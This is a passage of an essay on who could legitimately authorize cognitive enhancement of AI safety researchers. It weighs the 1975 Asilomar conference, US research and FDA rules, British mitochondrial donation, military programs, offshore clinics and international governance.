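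The most outspoken critics did not attend. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves and that the moratorium should continue until the public could take part. Berg had invited one of the signers, the Harvard geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, who did not come. Dworkin suspects that the critics stayed away because even a dissenting vote would have lent moral authority to whatever the others adopted. The organizers distributed the letter on the third day, but the conference never formally discussed it.

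Grace notes that the organizers had explicitly excluded the genetic engineering of human beings and the possible military uses of the technique in advance. That left mostly the risk that a dangerous organism might escape from a laboratory. David Baltimore of MIT told the opening session that the hazards mattered more for their purposes than the benefits, and that if the participants couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

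Apart from a talk by one lawyer on the first day, the organizers put off discussing policy until the third evening. According to Dworkin, they ignored earlier questions about it or ruled them out of order. Three lawyers then had 20 minutes each to speak. Dworkin alarmed the audience most by explaining that scientists might have to pay if their work injured someone, which he considered elementary law.

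### How they agreed

The organizing committee spent most of that night writing a statement of about 2,500 words. Participants received it at 8:30 on the last morning and had until noon to settle it. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, forced an early vote on whether work should proceed with appropriate safeguards, and participants overwhelmingly voted yes. Agreeing on the details was much harder. People proposed amendments so fast that Dworkin could barely write them down, and anyone who asked for more discussion was told that time was short and that the statement was not a legal document. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organizers were railroading the meeting.

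As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Four or five people voted against it, including Lederberg, James Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Anderson voted in favor, but later said this was because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. The nearly unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Dworkin compares the meeting to a colonial New England town, where the leading citizens made proposals and everyone else ratified them.

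The participants had agreed to keep a few experiments off-limits and resume the rest, with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. These were both physical, such as specially equipped laboratories, and biological, such as weakened bacteria that would die if they escaped.

On February 28, the day after the conference closed, NIH's new advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The organizers published a final version in *Science* on June 6, 1975, and NIH based its own 1976 guidelines on it. The guidelines were formally conditions on research grants, but Grace found that companies followed them too. NIH did not substantially relax the restrictions until the end of 1978.

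Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) uses the philosophy of language to explain why this worked. The scientists had made a promise about their own conduct. They had no authority over anyone else, but their promise was specific enough for NIH, which did have authority, to turn it into a rule for the whole field.

### The case for the scientists

Defenders of Asilomar first point out that the scientists stopped before anyone had been hurt. Berg and his colleagues had a powerful new method in a competitive field, and they put off experiments that might have made their reputations. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four lawyers at the meeting quoted a scientist who had called it an amazing show of self-denial. The lawyer saw the conference as a precedent for agreeing on international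 limits to new science.

Dworkin severely criticized the meeting as an institution but defended the people who ran it. They told the public about a problem it had not noticed, let reporters watch them argue about it, and invited their opponents. He found it hard to believe that any of them was better off for it. Berg would probably have agreed at the time. According to *Distillations* magazine, he wrote to a senator in 1977 that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many of his colleagues.

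Berg later became more positive. In Grace's account, he believed that scientists gained a great deal of public trust by drawing attention to the dangers of their own research and accepting strict rules, and that they would have lost trust if somebody else had raised the alarm. This is the main support for the claim that the episode showed that scientists could govern themselves. They acted early, kept their word, and accepted limits that delayed their work and cost them money.

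The feared organisms never appeared, but we can learn little from this about how good the scientists' judgment was, because the danger seems to have been close to nonexistent. Grace thinks they could have handled somewhat greater risks by moving more experiments into the stricter categories. She is unsure whether they would have closed down a large part of the field if the work had looked too dangerous to continue, given how much they wanted to keep working and avoid regulation. Asilomar shows that scientists can accept a delay of some months, but it is much weaker evidence that they could permanently give up something they badly wanted.

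### Scientists alone decided

Senator Edward Kennedy is usually credited with the bluntest statement of the charge that the scientists lacked a public mandate. He granted that they had behaved commendably, but objected that they had made public policy in private by imposing and lifting the moratorium on their own. Time's *Doomsday* recounts that Kennedy began hearings on the new genetics two months after the conference. The Senate Labor and Public Welfare Committee's official record, *Genetic engineering 1975* (1975), gives the subject of the April 22 hearing as the relationship between a free society and its scientific community.

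The best reply to this charge is that the scientists needed nobody's permission to stop their own work, and a public agency made the final decision about how to restart it. NIH could have rejected the conference statement, and NIH took until 1976 to write permanent guidelines. But it adopted the provisional statement within a day, so it did not examine it very independently. The members of the public who would be exposed if something escaped had no part in the decision to resume.

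Kennedy wanted a permanent federal commission for biology, like those that regulated atomic energy. His bill died in a House committee, partly because the chairs of the committee and its subcommittee disliked each other, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Elected representatives had therefore considered taking over the decision but failed to, which left the scientists' rules in place. It is hard to treat that outcome as public consent when it resulted partly from a personal feud.

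### Safety without purposes

A different charge, associated with the historian Charles Weiner, who interviewed participants soon after the conference, is that the scientists discussed how to do the research safely but never asked what it was for. Dworkin's recollections support this. He says no one raised the possibility of not doing recombinant DNA research at all, and that by 1975 there was too much excitement for it to have been a serious question. Some participants had doubts, but the agenda gave them little chance to raise them. According to Dixon's *Tinkering with genes* (*Spectator*, 1975), Robert Sinsheimer, head of biology at the California Institute of Technology, told the Genetics Society of America in August 1975 that mankind had not yet earned the right to attempt genetic engineering.

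Defenders can answer that the narrow agenda was modest. Molecular biologists knew something about containing bacteria in a laboratory but had no special knowledge of whether people should redesign their children, and they would have claimed far more authority if they had ruled on that too. The narrow question was also one they could settle in four days. Grace mentions a later attempt to use the same process for stem-cell research, which apparently failed because the disputed issues were not scientific.

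This is a good defense as long as someone else takes up the questions the scientists leave out. It would be of little use to a committee choosing which safety researchers to enhance. The committee could leave infection rates and dosages to doctors, but it would have to consider purposes, because it would be choosing people for what they intended to do with their new abilities.

### The people at risk had no voice

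A dangerous organism that escaped would have reached laboratory cleaners and neighbors before most senators. A statement printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) distinguishes the risks researchers take themselves from those they create for a wider population, and insists that people at risk must take part in the choice. The argument from consent would have the same gap if a safety researcher self-experimented, because the researcher's consent would not cover risks to others.

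An exchange between two scientists at the earlier Asilomar meeting, in January 1973, shows why the lack of a public mandate mattered. They were discussing deaths that research might cause, and nobody in the room represented the people who might die. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be a small loss compared with the number of lives that cancer research might save. Watson replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the experiments and no share in the fame.

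One reply is that the risk was too speculative for anyone to say who should represent its victims. The outside critics were not a sample of the public either, since the signers of the Science for the People letter were biologists at Harvard, MIT and Boston University. Dworkin adds that it is unfair to condemn six organizers for failing to solve a problem of representation that nobody had solved. This clears them of bad faith, but they could have done more. The historian Sheldon Krimsky, whose criticisms Fredrickson summarizes, suggested asking health organizations for nominations and bringing in environmental and workplace safety groups. A committee that had arranged for 16 reporters could have done this too. Krimsky admitted that the organizers might have lost control of the issues in a more open process. Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon set up a review board of mostly non-scientists, so public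 participation was at least possible.

### Keeping the government out

The critics also suspected that the real aim was to head off regulation, and plenty of evidence shows that this was one of the aims. Dworkin heard speakers say repeatedly that avoiding outside control was crucial. Lederberg said he worried that the recommendations would become legislation. In Fredrickson's account, the lawyers' talks made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves. Norton Zinder, one of the original seven at MIT, later lobbied hard against a restrictive New York bill, which the governor vetoed in 1977.

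However, self-interest can lead people to write good rules. Dworkin had advised the scientists to regulate themselves more strictly than seemed necessary if they wanted to keep control, and several drafters told him that the legal session had influenced the final statement. Fear of Congress may have made the rules tougher. NIH could also loosen them as evidence accumulated, which is usually harder to do with a law. This defense of self-regulation holds only while the threat of outside regulation is credible. Safety researchers who had already enhanced one another in private would have much less reason to fear legislation.

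Dworkin's own objection hardly depends on the scientists' motives. When scientists decide what controls apply to scientists, anyone can accuse them of protecting their own interests, and they can't disprove it. He thinks an authority in a controversial field can't survive such an accusation, even if it is false.

Some scientists and journalists thought it was a mistake to involve the public at all. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium a silly emotional response. Victor McElheny, who covered the conference for the *New York Times*, explains in the DNA Learning Center's *Why Asilomar conference was a bad idea, Victor McElheny* that he expected it to provoke ill-informed political interference. Controversy did follow. *Time* reported that the scientists went home believing they had calmed the public, and that scare headlines came next.

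### Did self-regulation breed distrust?

In *Taking responsibility*, published in *Science* for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) disputes Berg's view that Asilomar won the public's trust. He argues that its main legacy was a model of self-governance rather than the particular rules of 1975. In this model, scientists take responsibility for their own work, keep the public's confidence, and so secure the work's future benefits. He allows that this may get the public to go along for a while and protect scientists' independence, but he thinks that in the long run it has produced "reactive distrust."

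The early reaction fits both Hurlbut's argument and McElheny's. People might have grown suspicious because scientists had decided without them, or frightened because scientists had publicly announced a danger. Any change in trust in science over the following fifty years would also have many causes besides one conference. Hurlbut's claim is most convincing as a warning about imitating the conference. If scientists learn from Asilomar that acting responsibly entitles them to decide alone, they will keep presenting the public with decisions already made, and people will eventually notice.

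### Later Asilomars

Scientists used Asilomar as a model again when the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier to alter human embryos. *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* (Botelho, 2019) observes that they did so repeatedly, even though scholars who study science had long criticized the 1975 meeting as insular. Critics on opposite sides objected to the proposals for a new moratorium. *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium* (Jasanoff, 2015) calls for applying the full force of democracy to the question, while the libertarian magazine Reason objected to another gathering of self-selected regulators.

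The US academies of science and medicine helped convene an international summit in December 2015. The organizers concluded that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. He Jiankui went ahead anyway. Most of his colleagues condemned him, but only a court could punish him.

The 1974 moratorium had depended on the field being small enough that a disapproving colleague could be a real obstacle. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist, told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people did the work in 1975 that they could more or less keep things under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he now believes that people other than researchers should also have a say. A small group might be able to control enhancement at first, if it needed rare surgeons or an enormous scanning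 project, but it would spread and become harder to control as it got cheaper.

AI researchers adopted both the idea and the location of the 1975 conference. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference at Asilomar that produced a list of 23 principles for AI. Signing the principles did not commit anyone to stop any particular work, and no agency was prepared to make them conditions of funding.

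The historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy tried to correct the original conference's faults when they organized a fiftieth anniversary meeting in February 2025. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that they brought together 300 people from six continents, including artists, social scientists and representatives of indigenous organizations. An attendee writing for the biotechnology group ISAAA AfriCenter noted that Africa, absent in 1975, was represented this time. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Campos opened by describing three ways people remember the first conference: as a model of responsibility, as a needless disruption of science, and as an elitist exercise that shut people out.

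The complaint about exclusion persisted. Kosmehl (2025), who works for the campaign group Save Our Seeds, attended on a grant as one of 50 "Next Generation Leaders." The website GMWatch, which published her account, called the conference exclusive in its introduction. Any conference of 300 people has to turn others away, and a more varied guest list does not authorize the guests to speak for those who were not invited.

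Including more people also made it harder to decide anything. The 2025 participants produced 27 documents called "entreaties," each of which needed support from only 10 percent of participants. Making Science Public points out that an entreaty asks others to act and does not bind its signatories, so a regulator has nothing to ratify. It welcomes the honesty about disagreement but concludes that it has become harder to hold anyone responsible. In its account, scientists set the agenda at both conferences while the public mostly watched.

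### Restraint and benefit

A group needs far less authority to refrain from a risky activity than to begin one. The biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 were asking scientists, themselves included, to hold back. If they overestimated the danger, the main harm was a delay in research, which might eventually affect patients but which NIH and the scientists could end at any time. Safety researchers who chose colleagues for enhancement would be giving their own group an advantage. If they misjudged a recipient, other people could bear the consequences for as long as that person lived or copies of an emulation kept running.

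The scientists stopped the work in 1974 and gave themselves permission to resume it at Asilomar in 1975. The restart is the better parallel for enhancement, and most of the criticism concerns it. But they allowed any laboratory that met the conditions to do the work, and their rules classified experiments by danger without naming who could do them. By contrast, a committee that enhanced ten researchers would give a lasting advantage to particular people, possibly including its own members, and withhold it from everyone else.

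Berg's argument about trust does not apply to enhancement either. Outsiders had some reason to believe the biologists because the biologists had given up something they wanted. Researchers who announced a large increase in their own abilities would offer no such evidence, however sincere they were. Outsiders would also have good reason to doubt their estimate of the risk. Grace reports that Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another of the Asilomar organizers, all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Scientists would probably be at least as lenient when judging the risk of enhancing themselves and their friends.

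Researchers could reply that early enhancement would be a sacrifice. The first volunteers might risk brain damage for work they would rather not have to do, and a dangerous enough procedure would deter people who only wanted status. This is partly right, and some volunteers would surely be sincere. But the risk to volunteers would shrink as the procedure became safer, while their advantage over everyone else would remain. People outside the committee would also be at risk, without having volunteered.

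Safety researchers could still follow the example of 1974 by promising not to enhance themselves or one another until somebody outside the field had agreed on who should go first and under what conditions. A government could turn that promise into a rule, as NIH did with the one made at Asilomar. But the researchers would give up the power to choose their own members for first access.

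## National governments

Unlike a committee of colleagues, a national government could turn safety researchers' promise of restraint into a binding rule, license and inspect clinics, hear appeals in court, and imprison anyone who goes ahead without permission. Voters can remove a democratic government if they dislike what it has allowed. No government is known to have considered enhancing AI safety researchers, so most of the evidence comes from how states already handle medical experiments, embryos and soldiers.

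### The case for leaving it to the state

If enhanced researchers might save or endanger everyone, the people who choose them should be elected. Elections are the only working way for millions of people to appoint and dismiss those who decide for them. They are crude, since hardly anyone would vote for a candidate because of her position on brain implants. But a legislature can hold hearings where opponents speak, and it can repeal what an earlier legislature passed.

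States also have separate institutions suited to different parts of this decision. A legislature can decide what enhancement should be used for, a regulator can judge the medical risk, and a court can check that both follow the law. A committee of safety researchers would have to do all of this itself. Officials at a medical regulator are also unlikely to be candidates for an implant, so they would have less personal stake in the decision.

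A state is also likely to last. An embryo edited this year would not become an adult until the 2040s. By then, a researchers' committee might have dissolved and a company might have gone bankrupt, but a health ministry would probably still exist and have its records.

This applies best to elected governments with independent courts. An authoritarian government can license and punish just as well, but its citizens can't vote it out, so its permission gives them less reason to accept the result. Even in a democracy, officials would at first have to apply laws that legislators wrote for other purposes. The United States is a good example of what those laws would let officials do.

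### Review boards and the effects they must ignore

In the United States, an experiment on people usually needs approval from an institutional review board. The main federal rule, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017; eCFR, June 2026 version), applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It would not cover a privately funded experiment that no agency regulated. Most drugs and implants would still come under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has its own human-subjects rules.

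If a university wanted to put an experimental implant into ten alignment researchers, the review board would have to find that the study minimized the risks to them, and that those risks were reasonable given the likely benefit to them and the importance of the knowledge. It would also check that the selection was equitable and that each researcher gave informed consent. But under the regulation, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as possible effects on public policy, as risks within its responsibility.

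This limit is sensible because a board that could block a study over its political consequences would be a kind of censor. But it also means that the board counts the importance of the knowledge in a study's favor without counting harm from its later use against it. That matters little for a blood-pressure drug, but the whole reason for enhancing safety researchers is what they might do to the world's future. The board would have to approve or reject the study without considering how this could go wrong.

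A bold board might get around the wording by arguing that what an enhanced researcher does after surgery is a consequence of the surgery itself, not of "applying knowledge" from the study. The board could also cite *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, in which SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommends that boards try to minimize research risks to living people who are not subjects. That advice fits someone who might catch an infection from a trial participant, but SACHRP did not write it with the design of superintelligence in mind, and it does not bind the boards.

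The requirement of equitable selection would not settle who goes first either. It directs boards to protect people who are vulnerable to coercion, such as prisoners and the poor, because researchers might otherwise shift risks onto them. With enhancement, outsiders may worry more that the subjects are getting a privilege. A board could reasonably accept that a study of safety researchers needs safety researchers as subjects, but it would have no particular skill in judging whether the right ones had been chosen.

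The consent rules would even hinder some safeguards. Subjects must be free to leave a study at any time without penalty, so a sponsor could not easily require them, as a condition of taking part, to keep working on safety or to stay away from AI companies. The sponsor might put those requirements in a separate employment contract, although a board could object that the job was an improper inducement. The board can suspend a study that breaks its requirements or causes unexpected serious harm to subjects, but suspension would not reverse any enhancement that subjects had already received.

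An emulation would probably get no protection, because the regulation defines a human subject as "a living individual," which describes the donor but not obviously a computer model of the donor's brain. Unless a court or legislature decided otherwise, an operator could copy, alter and delete emulations without a board's approval. If the donor had died before the scan, the project might have no human subject.

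### What the Food and Drug Administration can judge

A company needs the FDA's permission before it tests a novel medicine or uses a new technology on people, as Jewish World Review explains in an article on embryo-editing startups. The agency's expertise is in judging whether a product is safe enough and does what its maker claims. It could judge an enhancement the same way, though with difficulty. It would want evidence that the treatment raised some measurable ability, would probably accept less risk for healthy volunteers than for dying patients, and could require years of follow-up.

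The FDA could not tell whether a higher score on a reasoning test meant that someone was better at noticing their own mistakes, which is the ability MIRI cares about most. The agency is also not responsible for deciding whether having a few much more intelligent people would make the world safer.

The FDA also approves products for particular uses and does not choose who receives them. Once it has approved an implant for paralysis, doctors can generally use it for other purposes if they think it appropriate. A safety researcher might get an enhancement this way, and so might a hedge-fund manager, without anyone having decided who should come first.

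The FDA's competence also depends on politics. In *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, a commentary by lawyers who follow the agency, Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026) write that the administration has cut its workforce significantly over the previous year and a half. They report that the House Appropriations Committee is concerned about whether the agency has enough staff for its existing work. A government that wanted the FDA to oversee enhancement would have to rebuild some of the agency's expertise before adding more.

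### A ban inside a budget

Congress has used a rider, a condition attached to the FDA's yearly funding, to stop the agency from evaluating heritable embryo editing. For fiscal 2026, the rider is section 734 of a spending act (U.S. Congress, 2026). Under it, the FDA may not use its money even to acknowledge an application for research that deliberately creates or alters a human embryo to carry a genetic change its descendants could inherit.

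A company may normally begin a trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application unless the agency objects. If the rider had only stopped the FDA from answering, companies might have claimed permission by default. The rider therefore also treats the application as never received, so the trial cannot lawfully start.

By the end of fiscal 2026 on September 30, Congress had passed a stopgap law that funds agencies until December 11 at the latest, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Such laws normally carry over the conditions on the previous year's money, so the rider is presumably still in force. The House passed its fiscal 2027 bill in June, and Newberger and colleagues found the same ban in it under the same section number.

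The rider applies equally to edits that prevent Tay-Sachs disease and edits that raise intelligence. It does not cover most routes to enhancement, because embryo selection changes no DNA, edits to an adult's brain cells are not heritable, and implants and emulations do not involve embryos. Privately funded laboratory work on embryos is also lawful.

The rider is a real expression of what the public wants, but it is hard to interpret. Elected representatives renew it each year, and they could end it by leaving out one paragraph. The renewals might mean that Congress has thought about embryo editing and keeps rejecting it, or that few members want to be the one who removes the paragraph. Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances* reports that members of Congress asked whether a blanket ban could hold back work on some diseases.

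American law could therefore clearly rule out an edited embryo but conditionally allow an implant for ten researchers. No one would have considered in either case whether safety researchers should be enhanced before other people.

### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Britain has gone much further in working out how a state might authorize the first use of a disputed human technology. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, contain a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and incurable disease. In pronuclear transfer, doctors remove the nuclear DNA from a donor's fertilized egg and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA, taken from the mother's fertilized egg. The child gets its mitochondria mostly from the donor, and a girl may pass them on to her own children. Opponents objected to the technique because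 it changes inheritance.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), Britain's fertility regulator, convened an expert panel that assessed the safety and effectiveness of mitochondrial donation several times before the law changed. Progress Educational Trust's *Healthy children born after mitochondrial donation in the UK* is a sympathetic source for this history, since the trust campaigned for the change along with patient charities and the research funder Wellcome. The HFEA also consulted the public through workshops, a survey and open meetings. In February 2015 large majorities in both houses of Parliament approved regulations permitting the treatment.

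After Parliament gave its approval, clinics still needed a licence from the HFEA, which first had the expert panel assess the evidence again. A team in Newcastle then obtained a licence. The HFEA also had to approve each patient. According to HFEA (2025), patients qualify only if they are at very high risk of passing on a serious mitochondrial disease, and the regulator publishes all its decisions. It had approved 35 patients by July 1, 2025.

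That month, ten years after the vote, Newcastle Hospitals announced that seven women had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, all healthy at birth. Some faulty mitochondrial DNA had been carried over with the mothers' nuclear DNA. Progress Educational Trust's *Mitochondrial donation a triumph of scientific innovation and so much more* reports levels from undetectable to 16 percent in the babies' blood and up to 20 percent in their urine. These levels were low enough to count as a success, but they may vary between tissues, so doctors need to keep monitoring the children.

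Britain followed a much better order than Asilomar, where the scientists wrote the terms and a government committee adopted them the next day. In Britain, experts advised, elected representatives decided what the technique could be used for, and the experts then had another chance to object. The regulator could refuse a clinic or a patient but could not approve the technique for new purposes. Peter Thompson, the regulator's chief executive, describes its task as allowing safe use "for the purposes that Parliament agreed in 2015."

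The program was less open once treatment began. Center for Genetics and Society's *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* notes that the *Guardian* had reported an unspecified number of births in 2023. The Center, a watchdog group that opposes heritable gene editing, complains that the public could learn little between then and the 2025 papers. The families had a strong claim to privacy, and with so few babies, even a bare statistic could have identified someone. A program with ten enhanced researchers would have the same problem, but outsiders would have a much stronger reason to want the information.

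### What the same process would need for researchers

A government could copy most of the British steps, but each would be harder to carry out:

- Parliament would have to name a technique and a purpose. In 2015 the purpose was to prevent one group of diseases. "Making AI safe" is far vaguer, and legislators would have to say whether it included a job at an AI company or work on a weapon that might deter a reckless rival.
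- A medical panel could assess the procedure. Another panel would have to assess whether cleverer researchers would in fact make AI safer, and most people who know enough to sit on it are safety researchers. The government could balance them with machine-learning researchers who doubt the danger, and with specialists in security and institutional design.
- The consultation would be more difficult to run fairly. People who met families with mitochondrial disease could at least see the problem. Here the organizers would be asking the public to weigh a medical procedure against a catastrophe whose likelihood experts dispute.
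- Individual approval would rest on merit and character instead of need. The HFEA asks whether a family has any other way to have a healthy child who is related to them. A committee on enhancement would be comparing candidates, and a losing candidate might take it to court.
- Somebody would have to supervise the recipients afterwards, perhaps for life. The HFEA has no say over what the Newcastle children do when they grow up, and nobody thinks it should.

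Britain offers the least guidance on the last step, where the danger to other people would arise. If Parliament was wrong in 2015, the treatment could harm the children and perhaps their descendants, but the slow start gave the regulator time to notice a problem while there were few such children. With enhancement, the first few recipients might have the greatest effect on others, so a slow start would protect patients better than it protected everyone else.

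Individual licensing would also work only for a small program. A regulator can approve 35 patients one by one, but a state that wanted the large numbers Benson-Tilsen hopes for would have to leave each choice to parents and doctors.

However, a competent state could do each of the five things on this list. Parliaments have legislated on vague purposes before, and security agencies already judge character. A government that did all five in public would have a far better claim to authorize enhancement than a group of colleagues would.

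### Soldiers and secret programs

A defense ministry might be able to authorize access more quickly. Armed forces already test candidates, ask volunteers to accept serious danger, and hold people to secrecy long after they leave. These powers would help enforce conditions on enhanced researchers.

In 2020 France's defense ethics committee, which advises the armed forces ministry, published an opinion accepting research on enhanced soldiers so that France would not fall behind other countries. It ruled out changes that would weaken a soldier's control over the use of force, impair free will, or prevent a return to civilian life. These limits were written for soldiers, but they would be sensible for AI researchers too. They would be difficult to apply, because a treatment meant to improve someone's judgment will change how that person makes decisions. A recipient whose abilities had moved far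 outside the human range might also find it hard to return to civilian life.

The American research rule nominally applies to research by military personnel, and it lists the Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency as examples of covered agencies. But according to the text in the eCFR, the head of each agency makes the final judgment on whether an activity is covered. The head can also waive the rule for particular research if the replacement procedures respect the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for experiments on people. The agency must publish the waiver and the reasons for it, unless a statute or executive order requires otherwise.

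A wider gap is that "authorized operational activities" in support of defense or intelligence do not count as research, and each agency determines which activities those are. An agency that enhanced ten AI researchers to use their abilities, rather than to study them, could argue that no review board needed to see the plan. That argument would be weak if the treatment were experimental and doctors were collecting data to improve it, but in a secret program few people outside the agency could make that objection.

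Consent is less reliable when a superior asks for it. A soldier who turns down an enhancement may fear losing a promotion or posting, even if the officer who offered it promises that refusing will have no consequences. A civilian researcher is in much the same position when the agency offering the enhancement also controls their clearance and salary. The ordinary rule requires investigators to minimize coercion and undue influence, which is hard to do when the person asking is the volunteer's boss.

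Secrecy would also remove most of what makes a state a good choice of authorizer, though the state would keep its power to act. A volunteer may be unable to consult an independent doctor or talk to someone who withdrew. Voters can't object to a program they don't know about, and foreign governments that hear rumors of one may assume the worst. Oversight by legislators with security clearances would be better than nothing, but they would depend on the agency for their information.

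A defense ministry would also have little reason to use enhancement only for AI safety. If it could make ten people much better at research, it would want some of them to work on codes, weapons and its own AI systems.

### People outside the border

If Britain enhanced ten people and they helped build a superintelligence, the consequences would affect Britons, Brazilians and Nigerians equally surely, but the Brazilians and Nigerians would have had no vote on the decision to enhance them.

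Governments often make decisions that affect foreigners without consulting them, as when a central bank changes interest rates. A defender of national authority could fairly compare a modest enhancement to such decisions. The comparison fails for the program MIRI wants, because the argument for that program is that everyone on Earth may die without it. A government that justifies the program by citing a danger to the whole world can't also treat people in other countries as having no stake in the decision.

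A national government can legitimately permit an enhancement procedure on its own territory, protect the people who undergo it, and punish clinics that break the rules. Its mandate does not extend to deciding what the recipients may build with their new abilities, because most of the people affected by that decision are not its citizens.

One country's procedure doesn't bind other countries. Australia followed Britain and legalized mitochondrial donation in 2022, as AusSMC's *First babies born in the UK through mitochondrial donation* reports, while the United States still prohibits it. Careful work in one parliament may persuade another, but a government that wants to move faster can ignore it.

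### Governments that want an advantage

A government favors its own country over others, and some officials already think about embryo editing in competitive terms. Peter Marks, when he ran the FDA center responsible for gene therapies, said the United States might have to reconsider its ban if other countries allowed the practice. Citeline links the debate to fears that the United States would lose its lead in the life sciences.

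Rivalry between countries already influences the rules for ordinary medicine. According to Newberger and colleagues, the House Appropriations Committee complained in 2026 that 48 percent of novel medicines licensed globally the year before had come from China, up from 5 percent five years earlier. The committee told the FDA to reduce the paperwork for first trials in humans and to consider a pilot program closer to Australia's notification system. These may be good reforms, but they suggest that a government might also loosen its conditions on enhancement if it came to believe that a rival was producing better scientists.

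States do not always give in to competition, however. The embryo-editing rider stayed in place despite Marks's warning, and Britain limited mitochondrial donation to a narrow medical purpose for ten years even though it was ahead of every other country. But neither technology promised much national power. States have held back when they had little to lose by it, and they would find it much harder to hold back from enhancing the people who might design superintelligence.

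### Clinics in permissive places

Companies have already looked for countries that allow what the United States forbids. Preventive, a San Francisco startup that studies embryo editing, had raised about $30 million by late 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Business Standard (2025). Katherine Long, one of the *Journal*'s reporters, told KQED that the company was exploring other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where she said embryo editing is legal. Preventive says it wants only to prevent hereditary disease and will not begin human trials until it has shown that the procedure is safe. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the real business of such companies is improving babies.

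Another startup, Bootstrap Bio, considered Honduras. *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, from the Center for Genetics and Society, cites a Bloomberg report, based on information for investors, that the company might start pregnancies with edited embryos there in 2026 or 2027. Bootstrap Bio ceased operations in late 2025, before starting any such pregnancies, and a New York competitor, Manhattan Genomics, also closed. They cited money and internal conflict as the reasons, according to a news story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

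The venture closest to enhancing adults is also in Honduras. Próspera, a charter city on the island of Roatán, has looser rules, which it advertises to biotechnology companies as "flexible" regulation. *In a Honduran city, biotechs create gene therapy cocktails to fight aging* (Fattorini, 2025) reports that the Texas company Minicircle set up a clinical site there in 2021 to study the cognitive and health benefits of an RNA therapy. The trial is in Phase I, which mainly tests safety in a small group, so it is not evidence that the therapy improves cognition.

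These examples are weaker than they might appear, because two of the three embryo-editing companies failed and none is known to have started a pregnancy abroad. A foreign clinic still needs investors, skilled staff and customers willing to travel. A company that hopes to sell its treatment in America will also need FDA approval. The House committee wants to stop the agency from considering early trial data from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but not from Honduras or the Emirates. A company could therefore test its product in a permissive place and still submit the results to the FDA.

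A national ban that stopped nearly all customers would be a success for an ordinary treatment, but it could fail to prevent enhancement for AI safety. That might need only ten researchers, and they could travel to another country for the procedure. Their government could make it a crime for residents to have the procedure abroad, but it would have to detect the offense, and imprisoning the researchers would not reverse the edits to their brains.

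Emulation would be harder to move discreetly. No one could hide a project on the scale of davidad's plan, with hundreds of thousands of microscopes, from its host country. The project would need a government that wanted it there, and one that hoped to own the first emulations might offer to pay for the microscopes.

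## International bodies

A national government has no mandate from people abroad, and it may want enhanced researchers to help it get ahead of other countries. A treaty could address both problems by barring governments from enhancing anyone for work on superintelligence without permission from a body that they set up together and that answers to all of them. No such body exists, though both MIRI and Feygin et al. write as if humanity as a whole would choose.

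### Who is affected

Most people think they should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them, a view political philosophers call the all-affected principle. It is usually hard to apply, because nearly every decision affects somebody slightly and it isn't obvious how affected someone must be to deserve a say. Enhancement for AI safety avoids much of this difficulty, because if its supporters are right about the stakes, people everywhere have as much to lose as the officials who authorize it.

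A shared body would have practical advantages too. Foreign governments would know who the recipients were and what they had agreed to do, so they would have less reason to start rival programs out of fear. The body could also set conditions on the recipients' work that applied across borders, which no national license can do.

Some philosophers doubt that affected people need a democratic vote across borders. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that citizens of different countries can treat each other justly without giving up much of their states' sovereignty, because their countries don't yet depend on one another heavily enough to require it. His claim is about the present, and a shared danger of extinction would tie countries together more tightly than trade does. But it would do so on only one subject, which is a much better reason for a narrow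 agency than for a world parliament. Lefkowitz also thinks that even undemocratic international institutions can have some legitimacy because of what they achieve.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) sets out what gives an international institution the right to rule. If an institution has this right, people have a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them. The paper considers bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund, and does not discuss enhancement.

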